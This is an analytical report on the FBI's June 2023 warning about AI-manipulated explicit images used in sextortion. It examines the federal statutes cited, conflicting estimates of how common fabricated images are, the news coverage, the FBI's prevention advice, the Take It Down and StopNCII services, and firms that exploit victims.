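# The FBI's June 2023 warning on AI-manipulated explicit images and sextortion

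## What did the FBI warn about, and what was new?

On 5 June 2023 the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI unit that collects complaints about online crime, issued a public service announcement. It warned that people were altering ordinary photographs and videos to make sexual images, then using them to harass or extort the people shown. Some of the victims were children.

Sextortion means threatening to release sexual images of someone unless that person pays, sends more images or meets another demand. Police and child protection groups call it financial sextortion when the demand is for money or gift cards. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. Sextortion predates deepfakes and does not require AI. The FBI had warned about it three times in the two years before its June 2023 announcement,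 which refers readers to all three warnings.

### The earlier warnings

In September 2021 the FBI reported that IC3 had received over 16,000 sextortion complaints in the first seven months of that year, with losses above $8 million. Nearly half of the victims were between 20 and 39, and people under 20 filed the fewest complaints. Most victims said they met someone through a dating site or app who soon asked to move to another messaging platform. There the person started exchanging sexual material with the victim and encouraged them to send photos or join a video chat. Immediately afterwards the person blackmailed the victim, often threatening to send the images to the victim's family and friends.

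By the end of 2022, the FBI was warning mainly about the sextortion of teenage boys. On 19 December it issued a national alert with Homeland Security Investigations and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit that receives reports of child sexual exploitation (Barr and Mallin, 2022, *FBI issues alert on 'explosion' in child 'sextortion' schemes*). According to *FBI and Partners Issue National Public Safety Alert on Financial Sextortion Schemes* (2022), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, law enforcement had received over 7,000 reports of online financial sextortion of minors in a year, involving at least 3,000 victims and more than a dozen suicides. Offenders often posed as girls and approached boys aged 14 to 17, though the FBI had interviewed victims as young as 10.

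A joint warning with the police of four allied countries followed in February 2023, the broadcaster VOA reported. *Online scammers are the ones asking for nude photos and money* (2023), from the Canadian police (RCMP), describes the scheme as someone asking you for sexual images of yourself, then threatening to share them unless you pay. From October 2021 to March 2023, just before the June announcement, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations received over 13,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors, with at least 12,600 victims (NPR Illinois, 2024).

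The 2021 figures cover complaints to IC3 from people of all ages, while the later ones cover only reports about minors, so comparing them doesn't show whether victims are getting younger. Children who are ashamed or frightened may also never file a complaint with a federal website. In all three warnings, the crime begins when someone deceives the victim into making a sexual image or joining a video chat.

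### The announcement of June 2023

The FBI's new announcement, *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content* (2023), warns instead about explicit fakes made from "benign" photos and videos, which have nothing sexual in them. The FBI wrote that, as of April 2023, it had seen an "uptick" in sextortion victims reporting such fakes, but it gave no figures.

The offenders copied material that victims had posted on social media or elsewhere on the web, got pictures by asking victims for them, or recorded victims during video chats.

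Offenders then posted the fabricated images on social media, public forums or pornographic websites, or sent them directly to victims to harass or extort them. The FBI wrote that many victims learned their images had been posted only when somebody else pointed them out. An offender whose threat fails may also carry it out by posting the image. The FBI listed the motives as obtaining more illicit content, making money, and bullying and harassing others.

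When offenders made a demand, it was typically for money or gift cards, or for real sexual images or videos from the victim. Those who wanted payment threatened to share the manipulated images with the victim's relatives or social media friends if they didn't receive it.

The announcement gives only one line to the demand for real images, but it deserves more attention. A fabricated image is somewhat weak blackmail material because the victim can truthfully say it is fake. A frightened fourteen-year-old may think that sending one real picture will make the fake one disappear. But the victim can't deny a real picture, so the offender gains more leverage and can go on to demand money or more images, as the earlier warnings describe.

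### What changed

Sextortion offenders used to need sexual material from the victim. It was typically either coerced or stolen, according to The Record's *Deepfakes are adding an insidious edge to some sextortion schemes, FBI says*. In 2021, the FBI's first tip was never to send compromising images of yourself to anyone. In 2023, someone who had always followed that tip could still be sent a sexual image manipulated to show their face.

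Before AI, anyone with photo-editing skill and patience could fake such an image by hand, as Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Traces of Abuse*. AI removed most of the skill and time required. The paper, presented at a security conference in August 2026, examines how this affects police work and compares sextortion before and after generative AI through two invented users, Alice and Eve.

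In the older version, Alice and Eve meet on a dating platform, move to a messaging platform and exchange explicit pictures, and Eve then demands payment. IC3 had described nearly the same sequence in 2021. Wyss and colleagues took it from research by Edwards and Hollely, who found that most sextortion victims had contact with the offender on at least two platforms. In the newer version, Eve generates a sexual image from a public photograph of Alice and threatens Alice from the first contact. Eve needs only the photograph and a way to reach Alice, and a public social media account provides both.

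Losing that first conversation makes investigations much harder. Every exchange with a victim is a chance for the offender to reveal something by mistake, and a scheme that opens with the threat involves far fewer exchanges and fewer platforms. Each platform collects different details at registration and keeps different records, which police can compare to identify the person behind an account. If the extortion message is the only contact, police may have only one account to examine and nothing to compare it with.

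Eve does leave new traces, since an AI service may hold payment records or uploaded files. But investigators can hardly ask for those records until they have a suspect, so the records are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for forming one. As far as Wyss and colleagues know, the payment stage works as it did before, which leaves police a money trail in financial cases. They have no such trail when the offender wants images instead of money.

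The paper's argument rests on scenarios, and it includes no case files or count of how many offenders police identified before and after. The argument fits cases where an offender copies a posted photograph, and can skip the first conversation, better than cases where the offender asks the victim for a picture or records a video chat. Those offenders have had to talk to the victim first, which leaves traces. The FBI did not break its reports down by source, so readers can't tell from the announcement how often offenders skipped the first contact.

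AI gave offenders a new method, but they still use older ones. In August 2026 the FBI warned that offenders were breaking into social media and other personal accounts, stealing real intimate images and selling them on criminal marketplaces. Victims often then faced sextortion or stalking.

Read literally, the FBI's definition of sextortion in its June 2023 announcement leaves out some of the people the announcement warned about. The FBI wrote that the crime "involves coercing victims into providing sexually explicit photos or videos of themselves", followed by a threat to share them. Someone whose holiday photo an offender has altered, and who then receives a demand for gift cards, never provided anything explicit. Three sentences later the FBI counts such people among "sextortion victims", so the narrow definition probably made no difference to how agents handled complaints. It could matter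 more to readers trying to work out whether the warning applies to them. The September 2021 wording, a threat to distribute someone's "private and sensitive material", fits these cases slightly better, though a fabricated image is not really the victim's material either.

### The footnotes: speech, tools and four statutes

The PDF version of the announcement has two footnotes, and most of the law is in them.

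The FBI wrote in its footnote on deepfakes that synthetic content may generally be protected speech under the First Amendment, but that the bureau may investigate when the facts point to a violation of federal criminal law. Using AI to make a picture of somebody is therefore not in itself a federal matter. Agents need something more, such as a threat, a demand, or a child victim.

Federal law bans the interstate distribution of obscene images, which the First Amendment does not protect, but the Congressional Research Service (2022) explained that not all nonconsensual pornography of adults meets the legal test for obscenity. The law is much firmer on images of children. The government may criminalize an altered image that depicts an actual, identifiable child, according to the legal scholar Pfefferkorn, who calls such pictures "morphed images". Nine months after its June 2023 warning, the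 FBI was blunter than it had been in that warning's footnote. Its *Child Sexual Abuse Material Created by Generative AI and Similar Online Tools* (2024) warns that AI-made child sexual abuse material (CSAM, the term US agencies use for sexual images of minors) is illegal, including realistic computer-generated images.

In the same footnote, the FBI said that mobile apps, "deepfake-as-a-service" and other public tools, often available free online, were making it easier to alter or create images. "As a service" is a software term meaning that a provider runs the program and the customer just uses it, so the offender doesn't have to install or understand anything. The FBI added that offenders use these tools against "secondary, associated victims" too, which presumably means relatives and friends of the main target.

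In its footnote on sextortion, the FBI named four statutes in Title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*) that an offender may break, depending on the circumstances.

Section 2251(a) makes it a crime to persuade, entice or coerce a minor into sexually explicit conduct in order to make an image of it. A first offence carries 15 to 30 years in prison. As worded, the section covers demanding that a child send a real sexual image, but not making a fake from an ordinary photograph, since the child in the photograph did nothing sexual. It also covers attempts, so an offender can be guilty even if the child refuses.

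Section 2422(b) of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to use the internet, or another means of interstate communication, to persuade or coerce someone under 18 into illegal sexual activity. The sentence ranges from ten years to life in prison. The offender doesn't have to plan to meet the child, because a companion section counts child pornography offences (the statutes keep that older term) as illegal sexual activity.

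Section 2252A applies most directly to the fakes themselves. It covers sending, receiving, distributing and possessing child pornography, which the U.S. Code defines to include an image "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Congress added this definition in 1996, long before generative AI. A defendant charged over such an image cannot use the defense that no real child took part in making it. Two paragraphs of section 2252A closely match the scheme the FBI described. One sets a penalty of up to 15 years for distributing an altered image of an identifiable minor, or making one in order to distribute it. The other sets a penalty of 5 to 20 years for sending a minor a sexual image that is, or appears to be, of a minor, in order to induce the recipient to do something illegal. This second paragraph seems clearly to cover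 using a fabricated image to extract a real one from a child.

The image must show sexually explicit conduct, which includes the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, so a fake that shows only nudity may not qualify.

Section 875(d), an extortion law in the U.S. Code, applies whatever the victim's age. It makes it a crime to send a message across state or national borders that threatens someone's reputation, with intent to extort money or another "thing of value". *Pattern Jury Instructions* (2017), judges' model wording for juries, defines a thing of value as anything that has value to the defendant, tangible or not, which seems to include a sexual image. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant meant to carry out the threat or got what they asked for. Whether the image is genuine hardly matters here, since a convincing fake can damage a reputation as much as a real photograph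 can.

Three of the four statutes protect only minors. The FBI opened the footnote by calling sextortion a form of "child sexual exploitation", although the main text names "non-consenting adults" among the victims. An offender who threatens a 17-year-old with a fake and demands a real sexual image risks at least 15 years in prison under section 2251(a). If the victim is 18, the only statute on the list that applies is section 875(d), which has a maximum of two years. If the offender posts a fake of an adult out of spite and demands nothing, none of the four applies. The FBI offered its list as examples, and other federal laws on threats or harassment might fit particular cases, but in June 2023 it had no statute to cite that was written for adults whose fake images were posted without a demand. Congress passed one, the Take It Down Act, in 2025.

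## Was there evidence of a rise, and how did the press report it?

The only evidence of a rise that the FBI published in June 2023 was one sentence about an "uptick", as of April, in sextortion victims reporting fake images or videos. The uptick could reflect more fakes or just more victims willing to come forward. The sentence covers only cases with fabricated material, and it doesn't mention AI, although the announcement as a whole is about deepfakes. The FBI also didn't say when the uptick began or what earlier period it was comparing with.

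### How the wording drifted

Several of these limits disappeared from the news coverage within days.

The Record stayed closest to the FBI's wording, writing that "some" extortionists were using the technology and that the FBI had noted more reports from victims of fakes. The Verge's *Blackmailers are using deepfaked nudes to bully and extort victims, warns FBI* quoted the word "uptick" and applied it only to fake nudes, but described all of them as made with the help of AI. Reuters' *FBI says artificial intelligence being used for 'sextortion' and harassment* (Satter, 2023) opened by saying that criminals were "increasingly using artificial intelligence". Its next paragraph was more careful, describing an uptick in victims who said they had been targeted with doctored pictures. Satter asked the FBI for details on the Wednesday after the announcement but got no response.

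Other outlets left fake images out of their descriptions of the increase. The Hill's *FBI warns of ‘deepfakes’ in sextortion schemes* said the FBI had observed an increase in the number of victims reporting sextortion. Fox 29's *FBI warn against AI-generated deepfake content created for sextortion schemes* reported "a significant uptick in sextortion schemes since April 2023". The FBI hadn't called the uptick significant, and any count it made was of reports of fakes, not of schemes. Fox 29 also changed the FBI's "as of April" to "since April", which turned the date of the observation into the date the rise began. A Fox 29 viewer could reasonably have concluded that the FBI had measured a jump in sextortion over two months.

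Each of these changes is small, and a journalist on deadline has few ways to paraphrase "uptick" without a figure to cite. The timing may also have encouraged the focus on AI. The Hill noted that AI experts and industry leaders had called for a global effort against AI's risks the week before.

### Sextortion was rising anyway

The Hill's version was true, even though the FBI hadn't said it. The best evidence comes from the CyberTipline, NCMEC's reporting channel. Platforms file nearly all of its reports (99% in 2022), and victims or other members of the public file the rest.

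Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, worked with NCMEC on *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024). The study sampled four two-week windows a year between 2020 and August 2023, which together held more than 15 million reports of all kinds. NCMEC's analysts had already labelled some of these as sextortion. The researchers used machine learning to flag other likely cases, then checked those by hand. They found 4,366 sextortion reports in the eight weeks sampled from 2022, of which NCMEC's analysts had labelled only 44%.

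Thorn and NCMEC estimated an average of 812 sextortion reports a week in the year to August 2023. The average over two years was 559, which implies roughly 300 a week in the first year. At least 556 of the 812 were explicitly or probably about money. Thorn and NCMEC date the start of the rise to the beginning of 2022, more than a year before the FBI's warning about fakes. The typical case followed the older pattern, in which the images were real and came from a teenage boy.

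Australia's online safety regulator also received significantly more reports of sexual extortion in the first quarter of 2023, just before the FBI's April observation. NCMEC said such reports from children worldwide grew by 150% from 2022 to 2023.

Extortion complaints to IC3 also kept growing, from 48,223 in 2023 to 86,415 in 2024 and 89,129 in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). These totals include extortion unrelated to sex. The FBI counted more than 75,000 sextortion submissions in 2025 and referred over 5,700 submissions involving minors to NCMEC. People in their twenties filed the most sextortion complaints, at 22,061, about twice as many as people under 20. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop gave a 2024 figure of 54,936 for "sextortion and other forms of extortion", up 59% on the year before. The 2025 sextortion count is more than a third higher than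 that, but the two figures may not cover the same kinds of complaints.

This general growth complicates the FBI's claim about fakes. If twice as many people report sextortion, about twice as many will report fabricated images, even if offenders use them in the same share of cases as before. Reports of fabricated images would therefore probably have risen in the spring of 2023 even without better AI. To show that AI was changing the crime, the FBI would have needed to show that the share of cases involving fabricated images was rising.

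### How many cases involve fabricated images?

Published estimates of that share range from about 2% to 41%.

Thorn and NCMEC found that only 31% of the sextortion reports included any description of how the offender had obtained the images. Of these, 82% showed signs that the child had sent images in exchange for images from the offender. In 11%, the child reported sending nothing sexual but being threatened with a fabricated image. About 6% involved hacking. A report could fall into more than one category.

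In most of the fabricated-image cases in that 11%, the offender had a nude picture of somebody else and threatened to pass it off as the child. These pictures were not AI output, and many may not have been edited. Deepfakes and hand-edited pictures made up the rest, and Thorn and NCMEC did not publish a separate figure for AI.

The researchers took victims at their word. In a footnote, they concede that a child who was coerced into sending an image may expect less judgment for saying that someone hacked or deepfaked it, which would make the 11% too high. They also worked only from the text of the reports, without the attached screenshots and images, so they couldn't check whether a picture was real. Many platforms submit only a few sentences of summary, which can easily leave out that the picture was fake. Such omissions would make the estimate too low.

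The Australian estimate is almost four times as high. *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Institute of Criminology, reports a mid-2024 survey of 1,953 people aged 16 to 18. The researchers recruited them from commercial panels that reward members for completing surveys, and initially set quotas by age, sex and place of residence. About 24% of eligible people completed the survey. It asked participants whether anyone had ever threatened to share an intimate or nude image of them unless they met a demand.

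Of the 1,953 respondents, 220 (11.3%) said yes. Of these, 41.4% said the material had been "digitally manipulated", 50.9% said it hadn't, and 6.8% didn't know. Among those who had met the offender only online, 47.2% reported manipulation, compared with 32.0% of the others. The rate did not differ significantly between young men and young women.

The 41.4% amounts to 91 people. Even for a random sample, the margin of error would run from about 35% to 48%, and this panel was made up of volunteers. Wolbers and colleagues warn against generalising to the wider community, though they later suggest the 11.3% is probably close to the true rate among Australians of that age. The 11.3% figure is well above the 3.5% to 5% found in earlier American surveys. The researchers suggest the gap may reflect different definitions and samples, or a real increase. Panel members may also be unusually active online,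 which would matter because 29.6% of respondents with more than ten social media profiles had experienced sextortion, against 5% of those with one or none.

The lowest estimate comes from complaints to the FBI. In 2025 its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) marked 1,764 of 89,129 extortion complaints, or 2.0%, as "AI Related". The label means only that the complaint refers to AI. The FBI didn't say how many involved sexual images, and some probably concern other schemes, such as the fake kidnappings with altered photographs that it warned about in December 2025.

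Some AI-made sexual images will also be missing from the 1,764. IC3 gives each complaint a single crime type, so it may well classify a complaint about a fake posted out of spite, with no demand, as harassment and stalking. In that category, 763 of 21,557 complaints (3.5%) referred to AI.

Extortion does not stand out as an AI crime in these figures. AI was mentioned in 2.2% of all IC3 complaints, compared with a slightly lower share of extortion complaints and 6.0% of investment fraud complaints. The FBI's explanation of sextortion in the same annual report doesn't mention AI, and the report's examples of how criminals use AI cover business email fraud, romance scams, job fraud and investment scams.

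### Why 2%, 11% and 41% can all be right

Most of the gap between 2% and 11% comes from their different denominators. The 2% is a share of all extortion complaints, including those that never describe an image. Thorn and NCMEC calculated their 11% only from reports that described how the offender got the images. The same cases make up about 3.4% of all their sextortion reports. The 2% and 3.4% still measure different things, since most of the cases in the 3.4% involved no AI and some of the complaints in the 2% may have involved no sexual image.

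This correction doesn't explain the Australian figure, because almost all of the 220 victims answered the question about manipulation. The Australian figure is higher partly because the question was broader. Thorn and NCMEC counted an image as fabricated when the child said they had sent nothing sexual. If a teenager sent a real nude and the offender then altered it, the case would count toward the Australian 41% but not the 11%. The Australian survey's published rates imply that roughly six in ten victims had at some time shared intimate material with someone, so real pictures existed of many of them. Wolbers and colleagues also don't define "digitally manipulated", which respondents could have taken to include cropping or a filter as well as a deepfake.

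It also matters that every victim in the survey was asked the question, while Thorn and NCMEC could use only what a child or platform employee had happened to write down.

The victims also differ between the sources. Of the victims whose age and gender NCMEC knew, 90% were boys aged 14 to 17. In the Australian survey, young women were slightly more likely than young men to have experienced sextortion, and about a third of victims had met the offender in person. Wyss and colleagues argue that police may find it harder to spot an offender who opens with a threat and a fabricated image than one who leaves a long conversation behind, and the same may be true of platforms.

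Finally, victims often can't tell how someone made an image. A woman may be certain that she never posed for a picture but not know whether someone made it with AI, edited it by hand or used a photograph of somebody else. If she tells IC3 only that it is fake, her complaint contains no reference to AI. The FBI believes that many victims of investment fraud also don't realize how far AI was involved. Conversely, people who have read about deepfakes may blame AI for a picture that somebody edited by hand.

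Differences in definition alone can produce very different percentages. Suppose offenders threaten 41 of 100 sextortion victims with altered or fabricated images. Of those 41, 11 have never sent anyone a sexual picture, and 2 of the 11 mention AI when they complain to the FBI. Depending on the definition, the share of the same 100 people is 41%, 11% or 2%. The real figures come from different countries, age groups and years, so they can't be treated as subsets of a single population, but they don't contradict one another.

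None of the three directly measures how often sextortion involves AI-made images. As an estimate of that, the 41% is probably far too high because it includes every kind of manipulation, and the 2% is probably too low because it depends on victims recognizing AI and saying so.

### Did fabricated images become more common?

Thorn and NCMEC state that their data do "not yet quantitatively show increases" in sextortion connected to AI-generated images, and they cite the FBI's warning as a reason for concern. Using their study to confirm the FBI's uptick is therefore circular. The last period they analysed fully was in August 2023, two months after the warning, so their figures would not show a later surge. They did a lighter check that November but treat its result as no more than a hint.

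The Australian survey can't show a trend, because it covered people's whole lives and was conducted only once. Only 60 of the 220 victims said their most recent experience was in the past year, and 4 gave no date. Even if all 64 were among the 91 victims who had faced manipulated material, at least 27 victims had faced it before about the middle of 2023. This fits the FBI's statement that victims were already reporting fakes that spring.

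IC3's 2025 figures on AI have no earlier year to compare with. The FBI's main three-year table of complaints has no row for AI. Its table for people aged 60 and over has one, but it shows asterisks for 2023 and 2024, with a note that IC3 did not capture the category in those years. In the state tables, the FBI tagged complaints only for cryptocurrency in 2024 and added a tag for AI in 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* describes the 2025 report as the first to detail losses to AI-related scams.

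In 2023 the FBI warned of a rise, but its first annual count of AI-related complaints covers 2025. If it keeps tagging these complaints, its 2026 figures will allow the first comparison between years. An increase could still partly reflect victims becoming quicker to suspect AI.

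## How well does the FBI's advice fit the crime?

In its June 2023 announcement, the FBI made ten recommendations, most of them about prevention. It advised people to limit what they post, search the web for misuse of their pictures, and be careful with contacts and accounts. Only one of the ten, the advice not to pay, was mainly for people who had already received a threat. At the end of the announcement, the FBI separately asked victims to keep the evidence and report the crime.

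### Limiting what people post

The FBI urged people to be careful when posting or messaging personal photos, particularly photos of children. It recommended private profiles, private friends lists and parental monitoring. It also suggested researching each platform's privacy and data retention policies before uploading anything, but few people will do this.

In the Australian survey of 16- to 18-year-olds, Wolbers and colleagues found that 10.4% of those who usually kept their accounts private had experienced sextortion, compared with 15.2% of those who usually kept them public. This association doesn't prove that private settings protect anyone. Teenagers with public accounts may also use more platforms or talk to more strangers, and the researchers didn't adjust for such differences. They also asked about usual settings but about extortion at any time in the past, so some respondents may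 have made their accounts private because they had been extorted.

Even if the privacy settings explained the whole gap, making every account private would lower the overall rate of 11.3% by less than one percentage point. Together, the three rates imply that about four in five respondents already kept their accounts private.

Offenders also need very little material. In the fabricated-image cases that Thorn and NCMEC found, offenders usually passed off someone else's nude as the child's, which took only a faceless nude and an ordinary picture of the child's face. A profile picture is enough, and many platforms show it to strangers even when the account is private. A school, a sports club or a relative may post other pictures. An offender who knows the victim in person may already be on the victim's friends list.

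Hiding the friends list may do more good than hiding the photos, though neither study measured this. A threat to send a fake to relatives and friends is weaker if the offender can't find out who they are.

### Searching for misuse

The FBI recommended that people frequently search for their own and their children's names, addresses and phone numbers. It also suggested reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture on the web. This advice suits cases where someone posts a fake on a public site to harass the victim, who might otherwise hear of it only from somebody else.

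But search engines don't cover private messages. Thorn and NCMEC found that in many of the reports to NCMEC where victims said the offender had shared their images, the images went privately to a limited number of people. A teenager whose faked image is circulating in a school group chat could search every week without finding it.

Offenders seem to share the images much less often than they threaten to. Of 1,837 reports that named a platform where the offender threatened to share the images, 102 confirmed that the offender had shared them. The true number may be higher, since some victims don't yet know or choose not to say.

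### Contacts and accounts

The FBI also advised caution with friend requests, video calls and strangers who immediately ask for pictures. It warned that a friend who starts behaving oddly online may have had their account hacked, and it recommended strong passwords and multi-factor authentication (a second check at login).

Most of this advice suits the older form of sextortion, in which the offender first tricks the victim into sending something. Of the 142 Australian victims who had met the offender only online, 90.9% said the offender contacted them first, and about half said the offender asked them to move to another platform. The FBI described this tactic in 2021 but left it out of its 2023 advice.

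Victims have little time to become suspicious. In the same survey, 45.9% of all sextortion victims received the first threat less than a day after first contact. In the scenario that Wyss and colleagues describe, the offender opens with a threat and a fake made from a public photo, so the victim has no friend request to decline. A strong password protects the real images stored in an account, but not public photos that anyone can copy.

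### Responding to a threat

The FBI told people not to give strangers money or anything else of value, because complying doesn't guarantee that the offender will keep the images private.

Offenders work hard to keep victims from following that advice. Thorn and NCMEC found that offenders exaggerated the consequences in 38% of sextortion reports that included chat logs, claiming that the pictures would go viral, that the child would never get a job, or that the child's life was over. Deadlines and demands for constant contact each appeared in fewer than 10% of these reports. Many threats were nearly identical from victim to victim, as if scripted. Thorn and NCMEC believe the aim is to make children pay before they have time to think or find help.

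There is little evidence on what happens after victims pay. Only 8.9% of the reports described any effect on the victim. Of those, 38% mentioned a payment, and 27% of the victims who paid described further demands. This means that about 3% of all the reports mention a payment, and fewer than 1% mention a demand after it. Thorn and NCMEC also cite a study of Reddit posts by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which found further demands in 93% of posts that discussed paying.

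The true rate of further demands after payment probably lies between 27% and 93%. The lower figure can miss later demands because some children file a report within an hour of paying, and the higher one may be inflated because people whose trouble continues have more reason to post on a forum. Both figures support the FBI's point that payment guarantees nothing, but neither measures what happens to victims who refuse to pay. Offenders seem willing to bargain, since the median of the largest demands was $390 and the median of the largest payments was $100.

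The FBI's wording also leaves out demands for real sexual images, mentioning only money and items of value, although the same announcement describes offenders who demand such images. In the Australian survey, 20.0% of victims complied with a demand. More intimate material was sent by 15.5%, while 9.1% sent money, a gift card or something else of financial value. Readers could infer from the FBI's general caution about sending pictures to strangers that they should refuse this demand too, but the advice would have been clearer if it had told them never to send real images in response to a threat involving fake ones.

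Thorn and NCMEC recommend that victims report the extortion to NCMEC and the platform, block the offender, and generally not pay. The FBI's announcement doesn't mention blocking the offender or reporting to the platform, but it does ask victims to keep usernames, email addresses, platform names, photos and videos. A few messages may be all the evidence police have, so it makes sense to save them before blocking the sender.

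### The Take It Down service

The FBI also referred victims to Take It Down, a service that NCMEC launched at the end of December 2022 with initial funding from Meta. The user selects an image on their own phone or computer, and the service calculates a hash, a string of characters that identifies the file. The image never leaves the device. NCMEC receives only the hash, which nobody can use to reconstruct the image, and adds it to a list that participating platforms can use to scan their services. A platform that finds a match can remove the image or limit its spread.

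The service needs the file to calculate a hash, so it can't help someone who has heard about a fake but doesn't have a copy. The FBI acknowledged this by recommending the service to victims "who have possession of the image or video files".

Even victims who have seen the fake may have trouble submitting it. NCMEC tells people not to download an image to submit it, and to use the device on which the image was originally taken. Those instructions are meant for real photographs, and a deepfake was not taken with the victim's phone. NCMEC advises people without the original device to make a CyberTipline report instead. It gives the same advice to anyone facing blackmail, even if they have already used the service.

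The hash identifies only exact copies, so a second fake made from the same photo would need its own hash. Platforms can't apply the list to encrypted services, and some offenders in the Australian survey asked victims to move to WhatsApp or iMessage. Because users are anonymous, NCMEC can't tell them whether a platform has found a match. The service also doesn't prevent uploads to sites that haven't joined.

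Facebook and Instagram were founding members, according to Meta's *New Updates to Help Prevent the Spread of Young People’s Intimate Images* (2023). In May 2026 the consumer technology site Techlicious also listed OnlyFans, the social app Yubo, and Pornhub and other adult sites with the same owner. That list may be out of date, because it uses a name that Pornhub's owner dropped in 2023. NCMEC publishes the current list on the service's website.

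Take It Down is only for images of people who were under 18 at the time. The FBI named no equivalent service for adults, even though it counted them among the victims. NCMEC's *Take It Down* page refers adults to StopNCII, which also uses hashes. *How StopNCII.org Works* explains that users get a case number and a PIN, which they can use to check progress or withdraw the case. Participating companies remove matches that break their own rules on intimate images. Techlicious lists Meta, Pornhub, Reddit, TikTok and X among these companies. Both services are voluntary for platforms and separate from the removal duties in the Take It Down Act.

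### Burden and blame

Nearly all of this advice is about how potential victims should change their behavior. One objection is that it puts the burden on the wrong people and may deepen victims' shame. Journalists, researchers and victims' advocates have made parts of this argument about online safety in general, but the ones cited below were not responding to the June 2023 announcement.

In February 2023 the news agency AP wrote that the standard warning to teenagers is that they can't take back a photo once they send it, and that this often ignores how many of them send explicit images under duress. Gavin Portnoy, a vice president at NCMEC, said the organisation wanted to change the adage that "you can't take back what is already out there". The FBI gave a similar warning that June, writing that shared content can be "extremely difficult, if not impossible, to remove".

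That is often true, but it resembles what offenders tell their victims. Thorn and NCMEC warn that threats of ruin can keep a child from seeking help, particularly if caregivers or others in the community say something similar. They didn't measure how often this happens.

Fakes make the objection stronger. A girl threatened with a fake made from her football team photo has done nothing that most people would call risky. If she then reads that she should have exercised caution when posting, she may conclude that the threat is her own fault.

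Wolbers and colleagues want platforms to do more to protect users. They call for young users to have the strictest privacy settings by default, which would protect teenagers who never read an FBI notice. They also want young people to learn about sextortion and manipulated images, so they still see a role for advice.

In the FBI's defense, a public notice can advise people but can't change a platform's default settings, and leaving out useful precautions would help nobody. The FBI also needs victims to come forward, because their reports help investigators identify offenders.

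This answers the complaint about burden fairly well, but not the one about shame. The FBI could have given the same advice and added that victims are not to blame, but the announcement contains no such statement. By contrast, in a June 2026 handout for the Take It Down service, NCMEC (2026) tells readers that losing control of an image "could happen to anyone" and that they aren't alone. Reassurance would also serve the FBI's purpose, since people who feel ashamed are less likely to report.

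### The later warnings

In December 2024, the FBI addressed manipulated images again, this time mainly as a form of fraud. Its *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) gives sextortion one line in a long list of schemes. It repeats the advice to limit pictures online and keep accounts private, and adds tips for spotting AI-made images, such as looking for distorted hands or inaccurate shadows. Those tips help people whom a fake might deceive, but the target of a fake nude usually knows it is fake and fears that relatives or classmates will think it is real.

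The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) describes a scheme in which criminals alter a photo from social media, send it to the person's family as proof of a kidnapping and demand a ransom. The FBI recommended agreeing on a family code word and always trying to contact the loved one before considering payment. This advice fits the crime very well, because one answered phone call can expose the lie. Sextortion victims have no equivalent defense, because proving the picture false doesn't stop the offender from sending it.

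The August 2026 warning about stolen intimate images mostly covers account security. The FBI advised people not to store sensitive pictures on social media or internet-accessible sites, and never to share login codes. It also improved reporting with a dedicated form where adults and minors can explain how the offender got the images and where they appeared. The warning's resources include a centre for victims of online exploitation and the Federal Trade Commission's portal for complaints under the Take It Down Act. The FBI did not tell victims in any of these three warnings that they weren't at fault.

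### Firms that sell help

Victims who search for help online may find companies that want to profit from their panic. The FBI's *For-Profit Companies Charging Sextortion Victims for Assistance* warned about them in April 2023. One company took $5,000 from a minor after falsely saying that the victim would be unable to go to college or get a job. The FBI stressed that police and nonprofits help for free, and that it is a warning sign when a firm discourages contact with the police. The FBI's June announcement on fakes neither repeated this advice nor linked to it.

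In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Digital Forensics Corporation, its owner and affiliated companies. *FTC says 'sextortion' protection companies deceived customers about services* (Johnson, 2026) reports the FTC's allegation that the defendants took at least $60 million from customers. A first package cost between $1,499 and $20,000, and staff then pressed customers to spend thousands more on monitoring. The FTC says the companies typically just blocked the offender through the customer's account settings, and invented chat transcripts to suggest that the threat had passed. *FTC: Company netted at least $60 million* (Smalley, 2026) reports that staff also allegedly reused saved map coordinates, usually in Nigeria or the Philippines, to convince customers that they had located the offender.

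The alleged sales method closely resembles the extortion itself. Johnson reports that staff followed a script and filled out a form after each call confirming they had used phrases such as "life altering" and "no coming back after this". They also suggested that an offender could alter a customer's real photo to show sexual acts with minors. If the allegation is true, the company used fear of manipulated images to sell its services.

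The FTC also alleges that staff told customers the police wouldn't help. In public, the company gave much the same advice as the FBI. Digital Forensics Corporation's *Sextortion Report 2025* (2025) tells victims not to pay, to document all communications and to report the crime to law enforcement immediately. The FTC (2026) announced that a federal court has temporarily halted the company's activities. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

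## What can law, platforms and toolmakers do that a warning cannot?

The FBI wrote its June 2023 announcement as advice to the public, but researchers and officials have since used it as evidence.

### The warning as evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of AI risks, cites the FBI's announcement only to support the claim that criminals use compromising AI-made content to demand money, business secrets, or nude images or videos. The FBI described demands for money and sexual images but did not mention business secrets, and the review cites no other source for that part of the claim.

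The review calls the lack of reliable statistics a key evidence gap and describes most accounts of sexual fakes as anecdotal. The FBI gave no figures either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes one measure of how common the fakes are: in a survey across ten countries, 2.2% of respondents said someone had generated nonconsensual intimate imagery of them. That figure doesn't show how many of them were also threatened.

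*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites the announcement as one of three sources on how offenders use synthetic images to coerce minors into sending real ones or paying. It cites a newspaper article, rather than the announcement, for the claim that such cases are rising. The paper doesn't mention the missing figures, but its use of the announcement doesn't depend on any. Its use of Thorn and NCMEC's 11% is more misleading, because it lists the figure among signs of the growing misuse of AI without explaining that most of those cases involved a nude picture of somebody else and no AI.

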